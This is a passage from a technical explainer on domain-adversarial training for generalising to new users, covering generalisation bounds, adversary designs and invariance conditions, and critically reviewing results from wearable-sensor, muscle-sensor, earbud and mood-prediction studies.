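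### Domains that supply no data

The bounds so far assume unlabelled data from the target domain. Domain generalisation provides no such data, so any guarantee must assume something about how a new user relates to the twenty known ones.

The usual assumption is that the new domain lies near a mixture of the training domains, such as 30% of one user's windows and 70% of another's. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) proves that if no two training domains are more than ε apart in H-divergence, then no two mixtures of them are either. This is because the probability of any set under a mixture is a weighted average of its probabilities under the training domains, and two weighted averages of the same numbers cannot differ by more than the difference between the largest and smallest of those numbers. An adversary that makes the training users indistinguishable from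 one another therefore makes all their mixtures indistinguishable too.

The resulting bound has four terms, as the survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) sets out:

- the errors on the training domains
- the distance from the new domain to the nearest mixture
- the largest distance between any two mixtures
- the smallest joint error for the new domain and its nearest mixture

Training can reduce the errors on the known users and the distances between those users, but it has no data for reducing the new user's distance from the nearest mixture. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) still uses this construction.

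A real new domain may not be an exact mixture of the training domains. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) extends the guarantee to domains that are no further from the training domains than the training domains are from each other. In an example adapted from the paper, one training domain has walking speeds spread evenly from 0 to 2 miles an hour and another from 2 to 4. A new domain with speeds from 1 to 3 is not a mixture of the two, since any mixture includes speeds below 1 or above 3, but the guarantee still covers it. However, the permitted distance shrinks as the adversary draws the training domains together, so a new user whose features did not move with the others can fall outside the guarantee.

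Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, give a compact bound of the same kind:

```
loss in new domain ≤ Σ πᵢ · (loss in training domain i) + L · W₁(new domain, mixture)
```

The weights πᵢ define the mixture, and the bound holds for any choice of them. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. L limits how fast the loss can change as the features change. If the new user resembles some mixture of the twenty known users, the detector will do about as well for the new user as it does on that mixture.

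Yeom and colleagues also split the gap between domains into a part due to label rates and a part due to changes in the features of each label. In the pinch data, label shift lowers the rate of pinches from 50% to 10% and raises the rate of other windows by the same amount. Multiplying each 40-point change by the detector's 10% error on that label adds 8 points in total, so the bound is 10% + 8% = 18%, compared with 62% from the Ben-David bound. Under conditional shift, footsteps add a spike to half of the windows without a pinch, or 25% of all windows, so the bound is 10% + 25% = 35%, which equals the actual error.

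This precision depends on labels from both domains. Yeom and colleagues get these labels during training by treating one training domain at a time as new, but the label rates and features of a truly new domain remain unknown.

More training users help only up to a point. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives a bound in which the terms due to limited data shrink to zero as the number of domains and the number of examples per domain grow. Another term, for the difference between training and new domains, remains however much training data there is, and Zheng writes that "there is nothing we can do about this term".

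Another approach is to assume that users are a random sample from a larger population. Statistical theory then applies to users much as it usually does to examples, and the guarantee covers other users from the same population. Wang and Bai (2026) argue in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* that existing theories of this type do not explain why generalising to new domains is harder than generalising to new examples. Their own bound depends on the curvature of the feature space as well as on invariance. For the watch, the random-sample assumption would be plausible if the twenty users were recruited at random from future customers, and much less so if they all worked for the manufacturer.

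### The term that training does not control

Domain-adversarial training targets two of the three terms in the Ben-David bound. The label loss reduces the source error, and the adversary's reversed gradient reduces an approximation of the divergence. The third term, J, depends on the correct labels in the target domain, which are not available during training, so the encoder receives no gradient from it. Any update to the encoder can still change J, because J also depends on how well a label predictor can do with the features. The same is true of the labelling difference in the bound of Zhao and colleagues.

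Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that estimating J requires target labels, and that anyone with enough of these would not need to adapt a source classifier. They ignored J in their experiments on reviews because a single good rule probably exists for all products, namely that positive words count in favour and negative words count against. In their earlier paper, they conceded that one can construct cases where a rule fits the source domain and fails in the target domain, but they believed that these do not occur in realistic problems if H is rich enough. Zhao and colleagues are less optimistic, and give an example in which aligning the features perfectly raises J from 0 to 1.

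## What should the adversary predict, and should it be told the label?

In the examples so far, the adversary receives the features of a window and predicts sitting or walking. An engineer can have it predict a different variable, and the features then lose information about that variable instead. If the adversary also receives the label, the features can keep any information about the variable that the label itself carries. The label carries such information when, for example, people pinch less often while walking.

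The table lists the main options and what holds if even an ideal adversary can do no better than guess.

| The adversary predicts | Outputs | What becomes independent |
|---|---|---|
| Source or target domain | 1 | Features and domain |
| Which user produced a window | 1 per user | Features and user |
| Whether two random windows share a user | 1 | Features and user |
| Whether two windows with the same label share a user | 1 | Features and user, among windows with the same label |
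| Walking speed, from the detector's output | Several, to describe a curve | Output and speed |

### One class per user

A binary adversary removes only the difference between the source and target domains. Suppose the same twenty people supply both the seated and the walking windows. Perfect training gives the two domains the same distribution of features, but the features can still show who is wearing the watch.

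If the features should hide the wearer's identity, the adversary needs one output per user. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct user. For an ideal adversary, the average loss is H(D | Z), the uncertainty about the user given the features. The encoder pushes this up towards H(D), the uncertainty without the features, and the two are equal only if Z is independent of D. With equal amounts of data from twenty users, H(D) is log 20, or about 3.0. A loss well below 3.0 means that the features still identify people.

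This adversary grows with every new user. For that reason, *Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Calatrava-Nicolás, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of windows instead.

### Pairs of windows

An adversary for pairs receives the features of two windows and outputs A(z₁, z₂), the probability that the same user produced both. It needs one output however many users there are. The losses are

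```
adversary, same user:         −log A(z₁, z₂)
adversary, different users:   −log(1 − A(z₁, z₂))
encoder, different users:     −log A(z₁, z₂)
```

The last line is the non-saturating loss, which trains the encoder to make different people look like one person. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of windows, so 20,000 windows give about 200 million pairs. Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues therefore sampled 25,000 pairs of each kind from two of their data sets and 5,000 from the third.

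If an ideal pair adversary can only guess, all users must have the same distribution of features. Any quantity computed from the features has some average a_u for user u. The product of its values for the two windows in a pair averages a_u² when both windows come from user u, and a_u·a_v when they come from users u and v. Averaged over all users, the first minus the second is the variance of a_u between users. If the two kinds of pair look alike, this variance is zero for every such quantity, so the users' feature distributions are the same.

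The choice of pairs matters when users have different label rates. Suppose one user pinches in half of the windows and another in a tenth. Two random windows from the same user then have the same label 66% of the time, compared with 50% for windows from different users. A feature that detects pinches perfectly therefore helps the adversary, so adversarial training penalizes it. An earlier method sampled pairs at random in this way. Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues pair only windows that show the same activity, which outperformed the alternatives in their experiments. If each activity is equally common among same-user and different-user pairs, the adversary can't use the activity to tell them apart, and the variance argument applies to each activity separately.

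### A continuous nuisance

Walking speed has no natural classes. An engineer could divide it into ranges, but the adversary would then treat 2.9 and 3.1 miles an hour as no more alike than 2 and 4 if a boundary fell between them. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, proposed an adversary that handles continuous values directly. A review, *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2020), credits them with the first adversarial method for making classifiers in particle physics robust to systematic uncertainties, such as errors in a simulation. A pivot, in statistics, is a quantity whose distribution does not depend on the unknown nuisance. The objective is

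```
E(θ, ψ) = L_label(θ) − λ · L_adv(θ, ψ)
L_adv(θ, ψ) = average of −log q(d | s; ψ),   with s = f(x; θ)
```

Here f is the whole classifier, θ contains all its weights, and s is its output. The adversary, with weights ψ, maps s to a probability density q over the possible values d of the nuisance. The goal of training is a saddle point, as in DANN.

Louppe and colleagues build the density from five bell curves, and the adversary outputs the centre, width and weight of each. An adversary that predicted only the average speed could miss a dependence between score and speed. Suppose the detector gives high scores at 3 miles an hour and low scores at both 2 and 4. The average speed could be 3 for both high and low scores, but the densities would differ.

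The best possible adversary has the loss H(D | s), which cannot exceed H(D). The label loss cannot fall below H(Y | X), the uncertainty that remains about the label given the input. Therefore

```
E ≥ H(Y | X) − λ · H(D)
```

A classifier that reaches this limit is both as accurate as possible and a pivot. Often no such classifier exists, because the nuisance changes where the boundary between the labels should be. In that case, λ sets the trade-off between the two, as before.

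Ganin and colleagues attached their adversary to the features, but this one receives only the classifier's output because of how physicists use the classifier. They count the events that score above a threshold and compare the count with the number expected without a new particle. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, trace systematic uncertainty to the mismatch between the data used to measure a classifier's performance and the data it is then applied to. If the score has the same distribution at every value of the nuisance, the nuisance cannot change the expected count.

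Making the features independent of the nuisance would achieve this too, since the output depends only on the features, but it is a stricter constraint than necessary. A pinch detector might work best by estimating the walking speed in a hidden layer and subtracting the arm swing that goes with it. An adversary on the features would penalise that estimate, while one on the output would allow it. A single number is also a much easier input for the adversary than hundreds of features. The drawback is that only this output becomes independent of the nuisance. If an engineer reused the encoder to detect a second gesture, the new predictions could depend on speed.

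Louppe and colleagues tested the method on recognising sprays of particles from a W boson among more common sprays. The nuisance was pile-up, an average of 50 other proton collisions overlaid on the one of interest. They applied the adversary only to the common sprays because they needed to control false alarms. The expected statistical significance of a discovery peaked at about 7 without the adversary and at 7.8 with λ = 10, but fell again at λ = 500. The same restriction could suit the watch. An adversary trained only on windows without a pinch would keep the false-alarm rate steady across walking speeds, while the share of pinches detected could still vary.

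### Marginal or conditional invariance

Marginal invariance means that the features have the same distribution in every domain. Conditional invariance means that this holds separately for windows with a pinch and for windows without one.

If people pinch equally often in both domains, conditional invariance implies marginal invariance, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose the only feature is +1 for a pinch and −1 otherwise in seated windows, and the signs are reversed in walking windows. If half the windows in each domain contain a pinch, the feature is +1 half the time in both. Marginal invariance then holds, but a detector trained on the seated windows gets every walking window wrong.

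When pinch rates differ, the two conditions conflict. Write D = 1 for walking, D = 0 for sitting and Y = 1 for a pinch. If the features are conditionally invariant, then for every feature value z

```
P(z | D) = P(z | Y=1) · P(Y=1 | D) + P(z | Y=0) · P(Y=0 | D)

P(z | D=1) − P(z | D=0)
   = [P(Y=1 | D=1) − P(Y=1 | D=0)] · [P(z | Y=1) − P(z | Y=0)]
```

Marginal invariance would make the left side of the second equation zero for every z. The first bracket is not zero, because the pinch rates differ, so the second bracket would have to be zero. The features would then look the same with and without a pinch and could not predict it. For a spike in the label-shift example, the brackets are 10% − 50% and 90% − 10%. Their product, −32%, is the gap between the share of walking windows with a spike (18%) and the share of seated windows with one (50%). With three or more labels, marginally invariant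 features might still separate some labels, but they cannot identify all of them perfectly.

*Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2019) reaches a similar result without assuming conditional invariance. It proves that marginal invariance and the best possible accuracy are incompatible whenever the domain and the label share more information than H(Y | X). With equal numbers of seated and walking windows and pinch rates of 50% and 10%, the domain and the label share 0.15 bits, so the two goals conflict if H(Y | X) is below 0.15 bits. If the input determines the label exactly, H(Y | X) is zero, and any dependence between domain and label makes the goals incompatible.

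Their example of such a dependence is WISDM, a data set of activities recorded with wearable sensors. Some unathletic participants avoided jogging and climbing stairs, and the researchers added other activities only after the study had begun. The activity therefore reveals something about the user even if everyone moves in the same way.

Conditional invariance also gives a tighter guarantee than the bounds that use a divergence. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, prove that under this condition

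```
source error + target error ≤ 2 · (highest error rate on any one label in the source domain)
```

This works because the error rate on each label is the same in both domains, and only the mix of labels changes. The invented detector is wrong on 10% of pinches and 10% of other windows, so under label shift its target error is at most 20% − 10% = 10%. Its actual target error is also 10%, while the two bounds in the previous section gave 62% and 56%. Features that are the same for every window also meet the condition, but the highest error rate on a label is then 100%, so the bound allows any target error.

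### Giving the adversary the label

In domain generalisation every training user has labelled data, so conditional invariance is easy to pursue. The engineer can train a separate adversary for each label or give a single adversary the label as an extra input.

Akuzawa and colleagues give the adversary only the features and use the label to set the encoder's target. They train the encoder to make the adversary's output match P(D | Y), the probability of each domain given the label, rather than to make the adversary fail. These probabilities can be found by counting. In the pinch example, 83% of pinches come from seated users, as do 36% of the other windows, so the target output is 83% "sitting" for a pinch and 36% otherwise. The features can then reveal only as much about the domain as the label does.

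*Learning Sleep Stages from Radio Signals* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2017) gives its adversary the predicted label instead. A device in the bedroom sends out radio waves, and a network predicts from the reflections whether the person is awake or in light, deep or REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. The nuisance variable is the combination of person and bedroom. Sleep stages are correlated with individuals, so even perfect stage predictions reveal something about who the person is.

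The adversary receives the features and the probabilities of the four stages, which in the ideal version are the true probabilities given the signal. The adversary then already has everything the stage reveals about the person, so the encoder gains nothing by removing information about the stage from the features. Zhao, Yue and colleagues prove that the best encoder keeps all the information about the stage and none about the person beyond what the stage probabilities contain.

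In practice the true probabilities are unknown, so the label predictor's output replaces them. With a gradient reversal layer, the change would look like this:

```
z = encoder(x)
w = stop_gradient(label_predictor(z))
L_domain = loss(adversary(reverse(z, λ), w), d)
```

The second line treats the prediction as a constant, so the adversary's gradient cannot pass through it. Otherwise, the encoder could raise the adversary's loss by making the stage predictions vaguer. This safeguard is incomplete because w is computed from z, so the adversary could infer the stage directly from z instead of using w. The encoder would then still receive a gradient against features that indicate the stage. The proof shows that the ideal solution is also an equilibrium of the practical version, but not that training will find it.

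Giving the adversary predicted probabilities has an advantage over giving it a single label. Sleepers often pass from light to deep sleep within a 30-second window, which then looks different from either stage but still has only one label. If the adversary were given only the label "light", it could more easily identify people with many transitions, and training would discourage the features that reveal a transition. Probabilities split between the two stages account for the difference. In the experiments, windows near a transition formed their own group in feature space, and this group was similar across people. *Using Legacy Polysomnography Data to Train a Radar System to Quantify Sleep* (2026) shows the same pattern in a later radar system.

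The 2017 model was right 79.8% of the time on people who were not in the training data, compared with 64% for the best earlier radio system on different data. The recordings covered 100 nights from 25 people. Adding the adversary lowered the loss on test data, but Zhao, Yue and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy without it, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the adversary.

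### Multiplying features by predictions

*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced CDAN, a method for images with no target labels. Its adversary receives every feature multiplied by every predicted label probability. With 100 features and two labels, that makes 200 numbers. If the label predictor gives "pinch" a probability of 1, the first 100 numbers are the features and the rest are zero. If it gives "no pinch" a probability of 1, the zeros come first. The adversary can therefore use different weights for each label.

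Giving the adversary the features and the label side by side is less effective than giving it their products. In the example with reversed signs, a linear adversary given both the feature and the true label cannot distinguish the domains, but their products separate the domains perfectly. Long and colleagues tried the side-by-side version with predicted labels, without success.

The table shows average accuracy on three collections of photographs and drawings, all with the same base network. In the last column, uncertain predictions have less weight in the adversary's loss.

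| Data set | Labels | No adaptation | DANN | CDAN | CDAN, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageCLEF-DA | 12 | 80.7% | 85.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Office-31 | 31 | 76.1% | 82.2% | 86.6% | 87.7% |
| Office-Home | 65 | 46.1% | 57.6% | 63.8% | 65.8% |

The unweighted version's lead over DANN grows with the number of labels, from 2.1 to 6.2 points. This is consistent with an adversary without labels sometimes aligning one kind of object with another, but there are only three data sets, and they differ in other ways.

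Despite its name, CDAN aims for marginal rather than conditional invariance. The predicted probabilities add up to 1, so adding the two blocks of 100 numbers gives back the original features. If the adversary cannot distinguish the domains using the products, it cannot do so using the features either. Perfect training would therefore make the features marginally invariant, so the detector would report pinches equally often in both domains. With true rates of 50% and 10%, its source and target errors would add up to at least 40%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind for both DANN and CDAN.

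### When the predicted labels are wrong

In the example with reversed signs, the detector predicts a pinch whenever the feature is +1. If the adversary receives these predictions instead of the true labels, walking and seated windows with the feature +1 are both labeled "pinch". The two domains then look identical to the adversary, so it provides no useful gradient, even though every walking prediction is wrong. The training losses don't reveal the problem.

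Partial errors can also do harm. Under conditional shift, footsteps caused 40% of the spikes in walking windows. A detector that relies on spikes labels all of these footsteps as pinches, and an adversary that compares "pinches" across domains then pushes the encoder to make footsteps look like seated pinches. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes this kind of feedback in networks that locate objects in images. When such a network trains on its own predictions, its systematic errors become labels and grow stronger in the next round. Confident false detections are the most dangerous because they are the most likely to pass any filter.

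The weighting in CDAN only partly helps. Each example has the weight 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of its predicted probabilities. For two labels, the weight is 2 when the prediction is certain and 1.5 when it is evenly split, so a guess still counts three quarters as much as a certain prediction, and a confident mistake counts in full. Long and colleagues found that correct predictions usually had higher weights than incorrect ones, but footsteps that closely resemble pinches could easily be an exception.

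A stronger measure is to discard uncertain predictions altogether. *Domain-Adaptive Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Image Classification* (2026) analyses an adversary that depends on predicted labels and finds that a stricter filter makes the remaining labels more accurate but covers less of the target domain. It also shows that wrong labels can make label rates seem to differ between domains when the true rates are equal. For the watch, a strict filter might keep mainly the moments when the walker's arm happens to be still, which need adaptation least.

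### What causes what

The choice between the two kinds of invariance also depends on how the data arise. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the requirement that a prediction should stay the same if the nuisance had been different and everything else had not. The watch should give the same output for a pinch whether its wearer was sitting or walking at that moment. Nobody can record the same moment both ways, so they ask which independence every such predictor must show in ordinary data. There are three cases:

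- If the label causes the inputs, the output is independent of the nuisance given the label.
- If the inputs cause the label, and a hidden common cause links the nuisance to the label, the output is independent of the nuisance overall.
- If the inputs cause the label, and the link comes only from how examples were selected, the output is again independent of the nuisance given the label. This case also requires that the nuisance and the inputs it affects add nothing else of use for predicting the label.

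The pinch detector belongs to the first case. Pinching and walking both move the wrist, and the sensor records the movement. If pinches are rarer during walks, even the part of the signal that walking does not affect differs between sitting and walking, but only because the pinch rate differs. Among windows with the same label, this difference disappears. The adversary should therefore be given the label, whether pinches are rarer because walkers have their hands full or because the engineers recorded fewer of them on the treadmill.

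Veitch and colleagues illustrate the second case with product reviews. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. The nuisance is whether the review is positive. Suppose that book reviews tend to be positive and that book buyers vote "helpful" more readily. Writing quality may be unrelated to how positive a review is. Among helpful reviews, however, a badly written one probably got its votes from book buyers and is therefore more likely to be positive. Looking only at reviews with the same label creates a correlation between writing quality and positivity, so conditional invariance would be the wrong requirement.

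The pinch detector could fall outside the first case, depending on how engineers obtain the labels. If an annotator marks pinches by looking at the sensor trace, the inputs cause the label. Asking participants to pinch at set times avoids this.

Veitch and colleagues penalised a direct measure of the difference between distributions, though they note that an adversary could do the same job. In the first test, they marked the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews to indicate an artificial nuisance, and trained a language model to predict the star rating. Here the rating causes the text, because reviewers write to explain their score. When they switched the marks, 1.4% of predictions changed under the best conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best marginal one. The best marginal penalty also made the model much less accurate. In a second test, the label was whether a product counted as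 clothing, and the nuisance was whether the review was positive. The marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did. In the test on helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label, the marginal penalty held up best when the link between nuisance and label changed.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a predictor can satisfy them and still react to the nuisance in individual cases. The requirement can also be too strict. People in the treadmill study changed their gestures to keep pace, so a pinch may produce a smaller jolt while someone is walking. A detector that fully meets the requirement must ignore any part of the signal that both pinching and walking affect, even if using that part would improve predictions in every domain.

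### Choosing the causal structure from data

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to avoid choosing an invariance condition in advance. Their method, SaCRL, considers three: conditional invariance, marginal invariance, and the condition that the label has the same probability given the features in every domain. It measures how far the current features are from meeting each condition, and training gives most weight to the one they come closest to meeting while still predicting the label. The idea is that useful features can meet the right condition, while meeting a wrong one would require discarding information that predicts the label.

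SaCRL identified the correct structure in artificial data and in data generated from known causal networks. It also outperformed fixed-condition methods on coloured digits and had the best accuracy on three image benchmarks.

SaCRL needs domains that differ enough to distinguish the three structures. If every user in the pinch data had the same pinch rate, conditionally invariant features would also be marginally invariant, and comparing those two conditions could not show which structure was correct. The theory also assumes that domains differ through hidden common causes, not through a direct change in how inputs and labels are related. SaCRL also needs labels from at least two domains, so it could compare twenty labelled users but could not choose a condition for unlabelled walking windows.

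## How well does it remove differences between users and their movements?

Most experiments with wearable sensors use the adversary to hide who is wearing them. Early work aimed to protect privacy. According to *Smartphone Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition Robust to Different Sampling Rates* (2021), Iwasawa and colleagues warned that activity-recognition features could identify the user, and removed the identifying ones without reducing accuracy. Bai and colleagues later found that adversarial training could make activity recognition more accurate. How far these results apply to a new user depends on how the researchers tested the network.

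### Testing on people outside the training data

In leave-one-subject-out testing, researchers train the network on every participant except one and test it on the one they left out. They repeat this for each participant and average the scores. The average estimates how well the network would work for a new person similar to the participants.

A random split puts windows from every user into both the training and the test data, which inflates the network's test score. If one participant always flicks the wrist before pinching, the network can learn that habit and use it to classify the same person's test windows. Overlapping windows inflate the score further. Researchers often cut a recording so that each window shares half its readings with the next. If they then assign 80% of the windows to training at random, about 96% of the test windows share readings with at least one training window.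 Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues criticise an earlier activity-recognition method, METIER, because its cross-validation did not guarantee that training and test users were different people.

A random split is a particularly poor way to test an adversary that hides the user. The test set contains no new users, so features that identify people can raise the score, and removing them may appear to make the model worse.

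With ten participants, leave-one-subject-out testing gives only ten independent results, even if the study contains thousands of windows. Each person left out also wore the same devices and followed the same instructions as everyone else, so a real customer may differ more from the training users than that person did.

### Three adversaries on three data sets

The study by Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues is especially useful because it compares three adversaries within the same system. It uses three public data sets:

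- PAMAP2, with eight usable participants, 12 everyday activities such as ironing and cycling, and motion sensors on the wrist, chest and leg
- MHEALTH, with ten participants, 12 activities and sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle
- REALDISP, with 17 participants, 33 activities (mostly exercises) and nine sensors

In each round, the researchers tested on one person, used two others to check for overfitting, and trained on the rest. For PAMAP2, this left only five people for training.

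Training had three stages. For 20 epochs, or passes through the data, the encoder learned to compress each window so that another network could reconstruct it. For 10 more epochs, the encoder also learned from the activity labels, while the adversary trained on the encoder's features without passing a gradient back to it. The adversarial stage then lasted 150 epochs and kept the reconstruction and label losses.

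The table gives macro F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. For each activity, F1 combines the share of its windows that the network finds with the share of detections that are correct. The macro score is the average over activities, so a rare activity counts as much as a common one.

| Training | PAMAP2 | MHEALTH | REALDISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.744 | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Reconstruction and labels, before the adversarial stage | 0.823 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
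| Adversary predicts which user | 0.787 | 0.889 | 0.939 |
| Adversary predicts whether two random windows share a user | 0.764 | 0.901 | 0.945 |
| Adversary predicts whether two windows of the same activity share a user | 0.864 | 0.907 | 0.965 |

On PAMAP2, the two adversaries that ignored the activity did worse than no adversary, probably because some users spent more time than others on certain activities. Penalising features that reveal the user would then also penalise features that reveal the activity. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The adversary that predicted the user reached 82.7% accuracy, slightly above the 81.8% without an adversary, even though its F1 score was lower. Accuracy gives common activities more weight, so the adversary probably harmed recognition mainly of rare activities.

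On REALDISP, all three versions with an adversary did better than the version without one. On MHEALTH the differences were small, and both kinds of pair adversary reached 92.25% accuracy. The study does not compare how the users in each data set divided their time between activities, so the explanation for PAMAP2 remains a guess.

The complete system also beat five earlier methods. The best of these on all three data sets was UIDFE, which has its own adversary for user identity and scored 0.765, 0.828 and 0.928. The new system's adversary does not account for all of the improvement, because on MHEALTH the new encoder scored 0.893 when trained on labels alone, well above UIDFE's 0.828.

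One person in PAMAP2 was much harder to classify than the others, whichever method the researchers used. *Deep Adversarial Learning with Activity-Based User Discrimination Task for Human Activity Recognition* (Calatrava-Nicolás, Miyauchi and Martinez Mozos, 2024), an earlier version of the study, notes that this was the only left-handed participant. PAMAP2's wrist and leg sensors go on the dominant side, so this person wore them on the left and everyone else wore them on the right. When this participant is left out, the training data contains only right-handed people, so the adversary cannot make the features ignore handedness. This participant is an example of a new user who does not resemble any mixture of the training users.

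An engineer who anticipates such a difference can simulate it. *OpenWatch* (2026) recorded smartwatch gestures from 37 people wearing the watch on the left wrist and 11 wearing it on the right. It then added a copy of the recordings with some of the sensor signals reversed, as if each person had made the gesture with the other hand.

### How much of the gain comes from the adversary?

The same-activity adversary raised the F1 score by 0.041 on PAMAP2, 0.019 on MHEALTH and 0.055 on REALDISP, compared with the version before the adversarial stage. Scores varied widely between users. On PAMAP2 their standard deviation was 0.143. With eight users, the average therefore has a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the gain. REALDISP provides better evidence because it has twice as many users and the standard error of its final score is about 0.009.

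These standard errors may make the PAMAP2 result look weaker than it is. The same eight people took part under both conditions, and some were harder to classify than others in each. If nearly all eight improved by a similar amount, the gain would be convincing despite the wide spread. Checking this requires each user's change, which the paper does not list.

Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues ran each experiment twice, with different random seeds for the network's starting weights and the order of the data, and averaged the results. Two runs are too few to measure how much the score varies by chance, particularly for adversarial training, which can be unstable.

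A bigger problem is that the version without an adversary had trained on the labels for only 10 epochs. The adversarial stage added 150 more, during which the encoder and the label predictor kept training on the labels, at learning rates ten times higher than before. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from the extra training on the labels. The obvious control would be to run the adversarial stage for the same 150 epochs with an adversarial weight of zero, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

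The exact training schedule is also uncertain. The 2024 version lists 15 and 5 epochs for the first two stages instead of 20 and 10, and keeps the encoder's learning rate constant, yet its scores are the same to four decimal places. At least one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

Another of the study's results makes the adversary's contribution look smaller. When the researchers varied the adversarial weight on PAMAP2 and held the other weights fixed, accuracy changed by less than one or two percentage points, which they present as a sign of robustness. But the last stage of training had raised accuracy by 5.2 points, from 81.8% to 87.0%. If the adversary caused most of that rise, changing its weight should have had a larger effect, unless even the smallest weight they tried was enough.

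The comparison between the three adversaries is more trustworthy because the rest of the system stayed the same. On PAMAP2, the same-activity adversary beat the other two by 0.077 and 0.101, which is good evidence that an adversary for users should take the activity into account. It is weaker evidence that such an adversary is better than none. The ranking would be the same if longer training improved all three versions and the other two adversaries cancelled the improvement.

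Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues also measured whether the features of different people became more alike. For each activity, they computed the Wasserstein distance between the training users' features and those of the person left out, before and after the adversarial stage. The distance fell for every activity in PAMAP2 and REALDISP except one, where it rose by less than 1%. It hardly changed on MHEALTH, where the F1 score improved least. The pattern is encouraging, but the distance also falls if an encoder makes all its features smaller, which doesn't remove information about the user.

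### Moving the electrodes

A muscle sensor raises a similar problem when its electrodes move. Tanaka, Nambu and Wada (2025), in *Mitigating the Impact of Electrode Shift on Classification Performance*, recorded 17 young men as they bent, straightened and rested the right arm. They repeated the recordings with the electrodes in the centre, 2 cm to the right and 2 cm to the left. The adversary, connected through a gradient reversal layer with λ = 1, predicted which of the three positions a signal came from.

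The main alternative was sliding-window normalisation, which subtracts the recent average from each reading and divides by the recent standard deviation. This returns a signal that has become weaker or stronger to a standard size. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a network trained and tested on the same position.

| Method | Labelled training data | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
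| No remedy | One position | −7.6 points |
| Transfer learning | One position, then some data from the new one | −2.4 points |
| Sliding-window normalisation | One position | −1.0 points |
| Adversary | All three positions | −1.0 points |
| Mixed training without an adversary | All three positions | +0.2 points |

Adversarial training recovered nearly all of the loss, but the benefit came from having labelled examples of every position, not from the adversary. Mixed training, shown in the last row, used the same amount of data from the same positions without the adversary and did 1.2 points better. Tanaka and colleagues had expected adversarial training to come out ahead. Normalisation matched adversarial training using data from a single position, and combining normalisation with mixed training gave the best accuracy, 69.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

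These results apply to familiar people and positions. The researchers divided each man's data at random into training and test sets, and they gave the adversary labelled data from the test position. A 2 cm shift is also fairly mild. They cite an earlier study of eleven gestures in which adversarial adaptation reached 75.5% after a shift, compared with 93.6% without one.

### New devices and new populations

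*EarDA* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger improvement in transferring activity recognition from phones to earbuds. A network trained only on 8,000 labelled windows from public collections of phone recordings recognised four activities from AirPods with 46% accuracy, and misclassified all the jogging as gentler activity. Training with a gradient reversal layer and 84 windows from the earbuds raised accuracy to 88.8%.

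The comparison is not a fair test of the adversary, because the 46% network had never seen any earbud data. The paper's formula applies the label loss to all the training windows, so the better network may also have learned from earbud labels. The earbud recordings seem to come from one person, because the procedure took 14 minutes for each of four activities, and those 56 minutes are exactly the length of the data set's 840 four-second windows. Lyu and colleagues split these windows at random, so their result is weak evidence of how well the network would work for other wearers.

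*UDAMA* (Wu, Spathis and colleagues, 2023) studied transfer between two ways of measuring the label. The task was to predict fitness (the body's maximum rate of oxygen use) from chest sensor data and facts such as height and weight. The source domain had 11,059 people whose fitness had been estimated from moderate exercise. The target domain had 181 people whose fitness had been measured directly as they exercised to exhaustion in a breathing mask.

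Predictions made with an ordinary domain adversary had a correlation of 0.617 with the measured values. The correlation was 0.621 with fine-tuning, which continues to train the source network on labelled target data, and 0.622 with training on the small target domain alone. The adversary did better than training on the target domain alone on other measures, such as squared error, but had no clear advantage over fine-tuning.

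Adding a second adversary, which predicts the mean and variance of the fitness labels in a person's domain, raised the correlation to 0.701. With two domains, there are only two possible pairs of mean and variance, so they contain no more information than the domain itself. Two ideal adversaries would therefore enforce the same invariance as one. The improvement probably comes from how the extra loss affects training, but it could also be due to chance because the test set has only 60 people.

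Populations can differ in more ways than devices do. *M3BAT* (Meegahapola, Hassoune and Gatica-Perez, 2024) trained networks on phone data from Italy or Mongolia and tested them on data from six other countries. The two tasks were to predict whether a user's mood was positive or negative and whether the user was alone. Training and test users were separate, and the scores are AUC values averaged over five splits. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives about 0.5.

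| Task and source country | No adaptation | DANN | Best version of M3BAT | Tested in the source country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, Italy | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Mood, Mongolia | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Company, Italy | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Company, Mongolia | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

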